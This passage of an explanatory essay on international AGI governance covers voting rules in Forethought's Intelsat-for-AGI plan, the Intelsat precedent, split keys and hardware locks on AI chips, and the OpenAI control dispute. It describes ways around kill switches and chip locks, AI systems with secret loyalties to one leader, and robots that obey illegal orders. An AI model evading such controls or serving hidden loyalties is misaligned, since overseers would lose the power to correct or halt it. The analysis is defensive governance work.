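Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to amend the treaty. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision, but its summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

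How much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on who buys the shares for sale, since shares owned by companies carry no votes. It also depends on whether the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. Forethought leaves this unclear, but those shares probably carry none, because the countries would receive them without joining or investing. Under the draft treaty, influence over decisions is a benefit of membership, and under the plan only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment sit on the board.

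| Who can vote | Voting points | US share of the vote | What the other eight founders need to block a major decision under the treaty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries that bought all 23 points, holders of the reserved 10 | 100 | 52.0% | More than 18.3 of the 33 points outside the founding group |
| Founders, countries that bought all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | More than 15 of the buyers' 23 points |
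| Founders, holders of the reserved 10 (companies bought the 23) | 77 | 67.5% | They cannot block it |
| Founders only (companies bought the 23) | 67 | 77.6% | They cannot block it |

If companies bought everything on sale, the United States would have the two-thirds of votes it needs without any ally. With 77 voting points in total, it would lose that two-thirds once other countries bought slightly more than 1 point. If the reserved shares can't vote, those countries would have to buy more than 11 points.

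If unsold shares carry no votes, the project would also begin in this position, before it had sold any shares. Excluding a would-be member is a major decision under the treaty, so the United States could keep its two-thirds of the votes by turning away countries whose share purchases would leave it needing an ally. It could also amend the treaty by itself.

The founders' consent rule would prevent this. The United States would need the consent of five of the other eight founders for a major decision, so any four could block it, however few shares they owned. Without the rule, which is missing from the plan, the eight may be little more than advisers. For a government thinking of joining, its absence therefore matters far more than one or two percentage points of equity.

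Even with the clause, the treaty has a large gap. A simple majority can let a member train a big model of its own, because this is not on the list of major decisions. With 52 percent or more of the vote, the United States could approve American training runs and refuse everyone else's, provided it accepted oversight to check that its model could not automate much AI research. It could also block any attempt to punish it for breaking the rules, because enforcing the treaty is a major decision and needs two-thirds of the vote.

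### Kill switches on American soil

The eight would then have to rely on physical controls such as the kill switches, but the treaty text omits these too. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse them. It offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other founders owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States could continue more slowly with the rest.

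A switch that any founder can use alone gives each founder a veto over running the AI. If the eight divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would own much less than 1 percent of the project and might not have a seat on the board, but it could still shut everything down. American negotiators would surely notice the mismatch. They might agree to a switch that needs several founders to act together, which would reduce the risk of blackmail but make an emergency shutdown slower.

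The switch would also have to work in the United States even if the US government opposed its use. American police could reach the engineers who maintain it, and a government planning a seizure would disconnect the switch before announcing anything. The other founders would need their own inspectors at the American sites, with authority to act on what they saw. Regular test shutdowns would also help, since a failed test would give the founders early warning.

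Another weakness is American influence over the eight, all of which rely on the United States for some of their defence or intelligence. Washington might need only to pressure five friendly governments, whereas Milošević had to replace whole governments to gain seats in Yugoslavia's presidency.

### How the real Intelsat divided its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origins to the space race. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and, in April 1961, put the first man in space. President Kennedy wanted a contest the United States could win, and the country already led in communications satellites. His government also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a private network that would mainly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to create a global network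 with other nations.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed Intelsat's interim agreements in August 1964. Each country's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Guam raised the American share. That share started at 60.1 percent, and the rules for admitting new members kept it from falling below 50.5 percent.

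Fourteen kinds of important decision needed all the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra share needed dropped to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

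In one respect, this formula bound the United States more tightly than Forethought's draft treaty would, because the United States always needed some votes from other countries, however many it held itself. Under a plain two-thirds rule, the United States could decide alone if it held two-thirds of the votes. If the negotiators of an AGI treaty rejected the founders' consent rule, they could use Intelsat's formula to ensure that at least one other country always had to agree.

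Members settled most questions unanimously. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the technology. The first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Negotiations on permanent terms began that year, as the interim agreements required. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. By 1979, Intelsat had taken over management from COMSAT. American officials had expected to lose influence and had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. But they cared most about the early decisions, and they had already got the kind of satellite they wanted, one that stayed above a fixed point on the Earth so that poorer countries could use it with cheap ground stations.

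Other countries had good reasons to stay in Intelsat. They earned a return on their investment, their firms could compete for contracts, and they had free access to the network's inventions and technical data. They also had no alternative. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but found they lacked the technology. They had no rocket of their own, and from 1965 American policy barred the launch of communications satellites outside Intelsat.

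Europe got its own rocket, Ariane, in 1979, and its regional network, Eutelsat, began operating in 1982. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat as well. Fibre-optic cables then took much of Intelsat's telephone business, and the member states privatised it in 2001.

### Is a satellite network a fair precedent?

Intelsat shows that a dominant state can share a strategic technology and give its allies some say while staying in charge. It also shows that governments can move fast, since they signed the interim agreements two years after Congress created COMSAT. Most encouragingly for an AGI project, the United States later accepted a smaller vote, as it had promised.

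The United States had reasons to keep that promise that might not apply to AGI. An international telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so the network was of little use without foreign cooperation. The United States also needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. It therefore depended on other countries for as long as the network ran, whereas the owner of an AGI could use it domestically without their cooperation.

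Both sides also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States was giving up control it expected to lose anyway, in return for the freedom to act as it wanted in the early years. Forethought acknowledges that an AGI leader whose advantage was growing would have less reason to make that trade.

No member could have used Intelsat to conquer the others. The armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications, and a country that lost a vote on a launch contract lost only money. Members of an AGI project, however, might have to rely on its voting rules to protect their independence.

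Forethought argues that some of the differences favour its plan. The benefits at stake are far larger, so even a small share would be attractive. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which gives them more bargaining power. Both points make states more likely to sign an agreement, but neither gives the leader a reason to obey it after the project succeeds.

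The draft treaty copies Intelsat's interim period, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. But Intelsat's members renegotiated while the weaker side was gaining strength, whereas five years after AGI the weaker side might have almost no bargaining power. If the talks failed, the interim terms, which favour the United States, would presumably continue. Members could also disagree about when the five years began, because an expert committee may have to decide whether AGI has arrived. It would be safer for the first treaty to set a fixed date for reducing the American share, so that nobody would have to agree to the reduction again.

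### Are several democracies safer than one?

Forethought wants democracies to run the project partly because it thinks a coalition of them is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. Each country would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. And few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so several who do are unlikely to hold power at once.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, illustrate the second argument with rough numbers. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a democracy's leader at any given time has authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders would have to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all four have such ambitions is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent.

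The multiplication assumes that each country's politics is independent of the others', but a war or an economic crisis can push many countries in the same direction. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a shock, and that each leader has an 80 percent chance of authoritarian ambitions during it and a 13.3 percent chance otherwise. Each leader's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that all four have such ambitions at once rises to about 4.1 percent, which is some 26 times the original estimate but still only a fifth of the risk from one leader.

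Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the essay, raises the related worry that political movements might compete for control across all the member states at once, because people often agree more with some foreigners than with their political opponents at home. If that happened, the coalition would have a single point of failure after all.

The comparison shifts in the coalition's favour over time, however. If each new leader of a single country has a 20 percent chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad leader in three is 49 percent. A coalition fails only if enough members have bad leaders in the same period. The president of South Korea, one of the nine founders, declared martial law in December 2024, and the country's parliament overturned the declaration within hours. In a project with a working veto, the other members could have waited out a longer crisis.

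This calculation should count the governments that must agree to an abuse, which can be far fewer than the number of members. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, ordinary decisions need the agreement of only one government. Major decisions need six with the founders' consent rule, but may need only one without it. So the claim holds only for decisions on which the allies have a veto they can enforce. Even then, a government with no authoritarian ambitions may consent to an abuse because it is unwilling to risk a quarrel with Washington.

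MacAskill and Hadshar also defend leaving most of the world's people without a vote. They argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while including everyone else would multiply it by only about ten more. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good system, against 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. These figures may justify starting with democracies, but they are little evidence of how members would treat outsiders. Chile's commanders showed that a group can protect its own members well while harming people outside it.

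### What the allies could still withhold after AGI

The allies' present leverage comes mostly from the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on chips, and nobody else can yet replace them. Forethought says the allies could threaten to stop supplying the United States, supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American AI, or close their markets to it. They could also start a rival programme, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. At the extreme, some states might threaten cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

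Forethought thinks governments would make the harsher threats only if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose everything. By then, the United States may already have the chips it needs. If the Netherlands refused to deliver ASML machines, it would limit future chip production but wouldn't affect the chips already in American data centres.

After AGI, the different kinds of leverage would probably fade at different speeds:

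| What the allies hold | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They can refuse to work on an American project | Little value, since AGI by Forethought's definition does their work more cheaply |
| Money and markets | They share the cost of training and buy AI products | Less value as AI expands the American economy |
| Chips and chipmaking machines | The United States cannot replace them quickly | Some value until it has stockpiled enough chips or built its own industry |
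| Data centres abroad | Half the project's computing power | Some value until it has built more at home |

Machinery should keep its value longest, because even an AI that is brilliant at engineering needs time to build factories, and chips wear out or become obsolete. People disagree about how much time it would need. MacAskill and Hadshar think it plausible that the first project to reach superintelligence could soon automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army rapidly and disarm its rivals without bloodshed. An ally's refusal to ship parts would then matter little. But they accept that nobody knows how fast progress would be, or how much a project would still rely on outsiders.

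Forethought's lead author on the plan has become less keen on an international project, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI improving its own software will accelerate progress less sharply. A milder acceleration would weaken the case for such an unusual organisation, but it would also make the organisation easier to hold together, because the allies would keep their leverage for longer.

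The plan could use up the allies' leverage early. Forethought suggests that the allies attract the United States by guaranteeing it a supply of the best chips, and perhaps by selling them to nobody outside the project. They would also stop training their own frontier models, which would leave them as exposed as Britain was after the war. The allies would do better to deliver chips and machines in instalments and stop if the United States blocked an inspection.

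European leaders already worry about their own dependence on foreign technology. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in December 2026 that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. ASML and the French AI company Mistral have agreed to develop computing capacity in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reports on a proposed strategy for Europe to hold 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Europe could fall back on its own computing power if a shared project failed, although 15 percent would be far less than an American share of one half.

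### MAGIC: one laboratory and a worldwide ban

An older proposal would restrict other AI projects much more tightly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution as the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set size. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the threshold Forethought later proposed. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs, and member states would stop exporting advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

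MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system in 2023. It would build more capable models only after that succeeded, and it would stop if it could not prove a design safe. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

A monopoly would make members' vetoes effective, but it would also make capture of the institution more dangerous. Whoever captured it would face no competitor of similar strength, and the export controls would hold back anyone trying to catch up.

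Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rules and set political feasibility aside, but they do suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. A small host could not easily use the laboratory to dominate the other members, but it could not defend the site against a great power either. All signatories would share in the benefits and help enforce the ban. For security reasons, however, few would take part in the most advanced research, and MAGIC would vet the results before showing them even to researchers from member countries. A government excluded from the research would have trouble knowing whether the people inside the laboratory were keeping to the agreement.

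### Merging the leading companies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed a version of joint development with his staff in mid-October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), he set out three ways the race to build advanced AI could end:

- An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit powerful systems before release and monitor computing power. Altman reportedly favoured this.
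- The leading laboratories would merge into one organisation, like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.
- One company would build an AI that improves itself, become far richer than its rivals and cut off their supply of chips. Altman called this outcome "terrible".

OpenAI intends to decide within a year which route to support. Inc. Russia reports that Altman also told staff that few proposals for slowing AI development were workable and that OpenAI could not risk giving ground to its rivals now.

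A merger would remove the pressure on companies to release systems before their competitors. It would do much less to share power among states. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes a consortium that supplies models to the participating nations. Nations that only received models would share the benefits but not the power. A merger of American companies would also put more of the world's AI capacity within reach of a single government.

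OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already planning a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start in late 2026 or early 2027. Because it would set standards for separate companies, it is closer to an inspectorate than to a merger, though Infobae calls it a smaller version of the merger idea. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. According to Inc. Russia, the three laboratories have not yet agreed on some of the main points.

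### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint AI laboratory in Paris, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. Their European Future AI Initiative has the European Commission's support and will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for scientific research.

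A consortium of states will pool public computing time and own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers and choose the projects. The founders value the resources for the initial phase at more than €1 billion. Most of this comes from private partners, led by the American chip company AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that they have pledged more than €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help.

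The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, a year's contribution would total about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That is a seventh of the amount for which members of Intelsat for AGI would need permission. Newer chips would raise the total several times over, but the laboratory would divide its computing time among many projects.

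The initiative therefore gives the seven states experience of pooling computers and running a laboratory together, but it does not test whether they could restrain one another. None of them has promised to stop training models elsewhere, and a member that left would not gain a decisive weapon. Germany and the Netherlands are also on Forethought's list of founders, so the laboratory could one day become part of a European bargaining position, though it would first need far more money, as well as chips from a non-American supplier.

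The laboratory's commitment to open science would also have to change, because once it publishes a model's weights, no member can veto what anyone does with them. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, but its founders have not yet decided which results and models it will release, or under what licences.

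## Several keys for one model: splitting control of weights and use

States that share an AI system and keep its weights secret still have to decide which actions their keys should block. The keys to a nuclear missile only have to prevent a launch, but a member could misuse an AI model in at least four ways, and a lock against one may not prevent the others.

| What the keys guard | What the holders approve | What a member can still do without approval |
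|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Taking the file out of a secure site | Use the model inside the site |
| Running the model | Letting the chips work for a set period | Anything the model allows during that period |
| Changing its instructions or training | A new training run, or the removal of a safeguard | Misuse the model as it stands |
| Particular dangerous abilities | Each use of, for example, its hacking skills | Cause harm that the members did not foresee |

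Preventing copying mostly means controlling what leaves the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires the weights to stay in enclaves, which are parts of a network with no outside connection except through guarded channels. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and no enclave may connect directly to another. Any transfer above a set rate has to travel on encrypted physical media. Because the weights are a very large file, limiting the rate of outgoing data makes them slow to steal, while staff can still train and run the model inside. In a shared project, however, the thief might be the host government, so the other members would need their own people checking what leaves.

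Locks on dangerous abilities are harder to build because a chip cannot detect how somebody will use its output. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. People, or another AI system they trust, would have to judge the request.

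### How to split a secret

Members could encrypt the huge file of weights with a short secret number and split that number instead of the file. Cutting the number into pieces would work badly, because each piece would reveal part of the secret and losing one would ruin the rest. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979.

Suppose three holders want any two of them to be able to recover the secret, which is 7. They choose a random slope, here 3, and draw the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each holder gets its height at another point:

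- 10, at x = 1
- 13, at x = 2
- 16, at x = 3

The holders of 10 and 16 can calculate that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so one step back from 10 gives the secret, 7. Any other pair gets the same answer, because two points determine a line. A holder who knows only the 10 can draw a line through that point with any slope. A slope of 2 would make the secret 8, and a slope of 9 would make it 1, so one share is not enough to determine the secret.

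Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a single share gives no hint of the key. If three holders must agree, the line becomes a curve that takes three points to determine, and a six-of-nine key uses a curve that takes six points.

Whoever chooses the line knows the secret. Members who don't trust anyone with that job can create the shares jointly, so that no one ever sees the whole secret.

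### Why an opened model stays open

Once two holders have worked out that the secret is 7, they know it for good. Decrypting a model likewise produces a readable copy of the weights, which needs no keys from then on. A holder who later regrets agreeing can destroy her share, but the copy will still run. More advanced methods let the holders decrypt a file without assembling the key, but they also end with readable weights on somebody's machine.

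A split key therefore works best for a model in storage. The weights are also unencrypted at first in the data centre where the model is trained, so the host could keep a copy before anyone encrypts them.

Lasting control requires chips that keep checking for permission. The holders would give permission with digital signatures, which prove that a particular party approved a particular message. Each chip would work only if enough holders had signed, and their permission could cover a single job or expire after a month.

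Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything going in and out. The processor could encrypt the weights so that only specified other devices could read them, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere. Opening the case would erase the processor's secrets and could also burn out the AI chip. The processor would need new signed software regularly, perhaps every three months, or it would block the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could require several states' approval for large training runs.

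*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each circuit sends a random number and must receive a signed licence in return, or it disables a small but essential part of the chip. The design requires recent permission to keep running because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that licences can reach the chips by any channel, so a data centre could stay offline.

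### How mature the hardware is

Most of this technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to use. The ones that matter most for shared keys are among the least developed.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Deployable now |
| Checking a chip's software with existing commercial features | Near-term |
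| Guarantee processors | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative, with no prototype |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it. Ansari finds that nobody has settled who the signatories should be, how to manage their keys, or what happens when one of them does not reply.

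According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. A project that created AGI sooner would have to rely on something other than this hardware.

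*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that current hardware can protect weights without purpose-built chips. In one of its examples, a company's model runs inside a protected part of the user's device. In another, protected programs move between devices in 0.7 seconds, but only with up to 16 kilobytes of data, and a frontier model is many millions of times larger. Ansari acknowledges that protection on AI chips does not extend across several chips at once, as a frontier model needs.

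The two papers also consider different opponents. Keeping a customer from extracting a model is easier than stopping a government that has the chips in its own building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) concludes that protected chip environments still need research into preventing tampering by anyone with unsupervised physical access.

Ansari argues that the locks don't have to be unbreakable. Even a state with specialist laboratories could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A flaw planted during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, since every chip would have it. Evidence of tampering is a reasonable safeguard for computing power, which an attacker would have to unlock chip by chip, but a weaker one for weights, because a single theft is permanent.

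In the meantime, members could supervise access to the chips. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to rely on ordinary locks, seals, sensors and cameras. If several members kept guards at each site, the arrangement would be closer to the one for the Thor missiles than to a fully automatic lock.

### Six keys out of nine

Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible".

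The United States would have a majority of the votes but only one of the nine parts, so it could not decrypt the weights without five allies. Any six of the other eight founders could decrypt them without the United States, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six are of this kind. Such a group could also run the model, because half the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

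An American president would probably object. The project could address the objection by encrypting the weights twice, once with a key only the United States holds and once with a key that requires five of the other eight. Nobody could then open the weights without American consent, and the United States would still need five allies. However, the United States could lock everyone else out by refusing consent or losing its key.

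To check the choice of six, suppose each holder has an independent 20 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to join in a misuse. The chance that exactly six are corrupt is 84 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³, or 0.28 percent. Including the cases with seven, eight or nine brings the total to about 0.3 percent.

Holders can also block a legitimate use. If each refuses with an independent chance of 20 percent, four or more refuse about 8.6 percent of the time, leaving too few to reach six. Other thresholds give different results:

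| Keys required out of nine | Chance that corrupt holders can open the model | Chance that refusals keep it locked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26.2% |
| 9 | Less than 0.0001% | 86.6% |

The nine holders would not be independent, which is a problem even if six looks like a sensible compromise. Five belong to the same intelligence alliance and could all believe the same false report. A single threat from Washington could change several allies' decisions. If the founders stored their keys in the same kind of device, one flaw could expose all those keys.

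If the key holders face the same 10 percent chance of a political shock as the four leaders in the earlier example, each holder's overall chance of being corrupt is still 20 percent, but the chance of six or more corrupt holders rises from 0.3 to about 9.2 percent. If refusals follow the same pattern, the chance of a block rises only from 8.6 to about 12 percent. Shared pressures therefore weaken the protection against misuse far more than they weaken the members' ability to use the model.

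Adding states to the group would not help much if they all followed the same ally or bought the same equipment. It would be better to choose key holders with different suppliers, rival intelligence services and elections in different years.

### Dividing authority inside a state

In practice, a state's officials hold its key, and a president may be able to give them orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) looks at this problem inside governments and AI companies. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

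Replacing human staff with AI loyal to one leader would remove the people who can now refuse his orders, and that loyalty could arise without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under threat of war buys robots and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. A coup would require only part of the army to be such robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

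An official with a key depends on other people in the same way. Analysts tell her what she is approving, guards protect the key, and engineers carry out her refusal. If AI systems loyal to the president did all three jobs, she would have little chance of using her key against him.

The report recommends dividing authority at several levels:

- In the armed forces, no one should command enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons could need approval from several senior officials, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective, and a court could veto unlawful orders.
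- In an AI company, opening a model without safeguards could require several people's permission. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review the code. Security has to work against the chief executive too.
- Contracts between companies and governments should let either side veto especially dangerous projects.
- Countries could share decisions through treaties like the Quebec Agreement.

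The Quebec Agreement is a poor model for the last recommendation because Britain's veto existed only in writing. The military proposal is better supported because it would split control of actual weapons among different parties.

Forethought also warns of secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to make the next model serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. If nobody noticed, all nine founders might turn their keys for a model that already served him. Split keys offer no protection against this, so outside auditors would need access to the training data, the code and the model's inner workings.

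Committee members could also stage a coup themselves if widely deployed AI systems deferred completely to the committee's reading of their rules. The report therefore recommends AI systems that refuse to help with a coup no matter who orders it, but notes that nobody yet knows how to write such rules for every ambiguous case.

These scenarios involve AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and none has happened. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that removing some would require another party's consent and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems right for opportunists, but a leader who had already decided on a coup would be harder to stop.

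### Who enforces a refusal

Suppose four founders refuse permission and the United States orders the American data centres to carry on. On ordinary chips, the model keeps running unless somebody at the site stops it. Guards from the other founders could try, but American soldiers could remove them.

Chips that need fresh signatures would eventually stop by themselves. But if the last permission was good for three months, the United States could keep using the system for almost three months after the refusal. Shorter permissions would make a refusal take effect sooner, but would also make a lost message or a slow government more likely to shut the system down.

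The United States might use the time to break the locks, pressure the four or build chips without locks. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that makes its own chips could leave only gradually, by producing unlocked ones. The delay gives other governments a chance to react, for example by withholding chipmaking equipment, but they still have to do the enforcing.

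A state that secretly defeated the locks on its own chips could then stop everyone else's by refusing to sign their next update. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an agreement in which states only verify one another's conduct would probably be more stable. The other states could abandon such an agreement as soon as they detected a breach, whereas under one enforced by locks they would first have to unlock their own chips.

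That argument assumes the others have comparable chips and models to fall back on. In the Intelsat for AGI plan, they would have stopped training their own frontier models, so even if they were free to resume, they might do so too late to catch up. Binding locks, if they worked, would be more valuable to them than to two equal rivals.

### Speed in an emergency

Nine governments could take too long to approve an urgent use, such as stopping a cyberattack on their power grids. Churchill took about two months to settle Britain's reply on the atomic bomb. Modern communications are faster. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC only had to deliver messages,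 and several governments would still have to agree to a request to use an AI system after receiving it.

A threshold helps because the group does not have to wait for its slowest member. If each of the nine members has an independent 80 percent chance of approving within an hour, at least six will do so in about 91 percent of emergencies, but all nine will in only 13 percent.

Stopping the system can require far fewer people than starting it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an American government project, any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted immediately. The request would be carried out by a designated colleague who had been kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate him. The staff might have to justify the halt to internal reviewers within an hour and to the board a few hours later. Moving to the next stage of development would require a supermajority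 of the board.

If a model is easy to halt, a disloyal employee could sabotage the project by falsely claiming to have seen a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because a model escaping human control might leave no time for a review, and requires senior approval for pauses longer than an hour. The case for easy halts is strongest during training, when the main losses from a day's pause are money and some of the project's lead. If hospitals or air defences depend on the model, switching it off may cause deaths, and an enemy could provoke a false alarm before attacking.

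Members could sign permissions in advance for a short list of emergency defensive uses. Once used, a permission should expire within hours unless six members confirm it, and the member that used it should not be able to renew it alone. Without that limit, a member could keep renewing its own permission, as Pinochet could with his emergency measures. The list would still omit some emergencies, and in those the members would have to choose between waiting and breaking the rule.

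### The five questions applied to split keys

While the only copy of the weights was in storage under a key that needed six of its nine holders, no founder could act alone. Once the model was running on ordinary chips, the data centre's host could act alone. Reliable locked chips would prevent this until the host found a way around them or trained another model.

Each founder could withhold a share or a signature, but this would have no effect unless three others also refused. A share would also be useless if someone had kept a readable copy of the weights. Founders who relied on their keys would therefore need to watch the first training run more closely than anything that came later.

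A breach would be hard to detect in time. Forethought recommends recording a digital fingerprint of the weights after training, so that people can later check for changes. This would expose an altered model but not a secret copy, since copying leaves the original unchanged. Locked chips could report which software they were running, but a member might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a hidden data centre.

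One founder could capture the others' keys by replacing or threatening the officials who held them, or by changing the rules for counting signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows an update to change how chips accept future updates, and allows different kinds of update to need different numbers of signatures. Changing the list of keyholders should therefore need at least as many signatures as the most dangerous use of the model. Otherwise, a smaller group could rewrite the list and then approve that use.

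If the keyholders didn't agree, stored weights would stay locked, but a model already unlocked on ordinary chips would keep running. Locked chips would stop when their permission expired, so a minority could threaten to shut down the whole system by refusing to renew it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring every major state's signature for new rules, but only a majority's to extend existing ones. Among three states, two could still threaten the third with a shutdown. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly accept a stricter rule and secretly keep some of its chips on the old one.

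## Company boards as a check: OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

Chips that could enforce a split key do not exist yet, so stopping a dangerous model is mostly up to the directors of the company that built it. In November 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, a plan for a nonprofit AI laboratory. The two men would sit on its board with Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, and two outsiders. Nobody would be allowed to release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

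### The dispute over control in 2017

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. They agreed to set up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50 to 60 percent of the shares.

In September Musk proposed a board of four directors appointed by him, plus Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members, and on a board of 16 his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes.

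His rule for new directors undercut that promise. Adding or removing a director required all but one of the existing directors to agree, so two objections could block either. With four appointees on a board of seven, Musk could have kept his majority as long as any two of them objected to new directors. He may not have intended this. In the same email he said he was very tired, and that the founders should probably lose if everyone else on the board was truly against them.

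Brockman and Sutskever replied on 20 September that Musk's terms offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one. They also admitted that they had not pressed him on control earlier because they thought their shares in the company were good enough, which means they had nearly accepted a financial stake in place of shared control.

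Nine minutes later Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. In January 2018 he said OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and proposed merging it into Tesla, and he left the following month.

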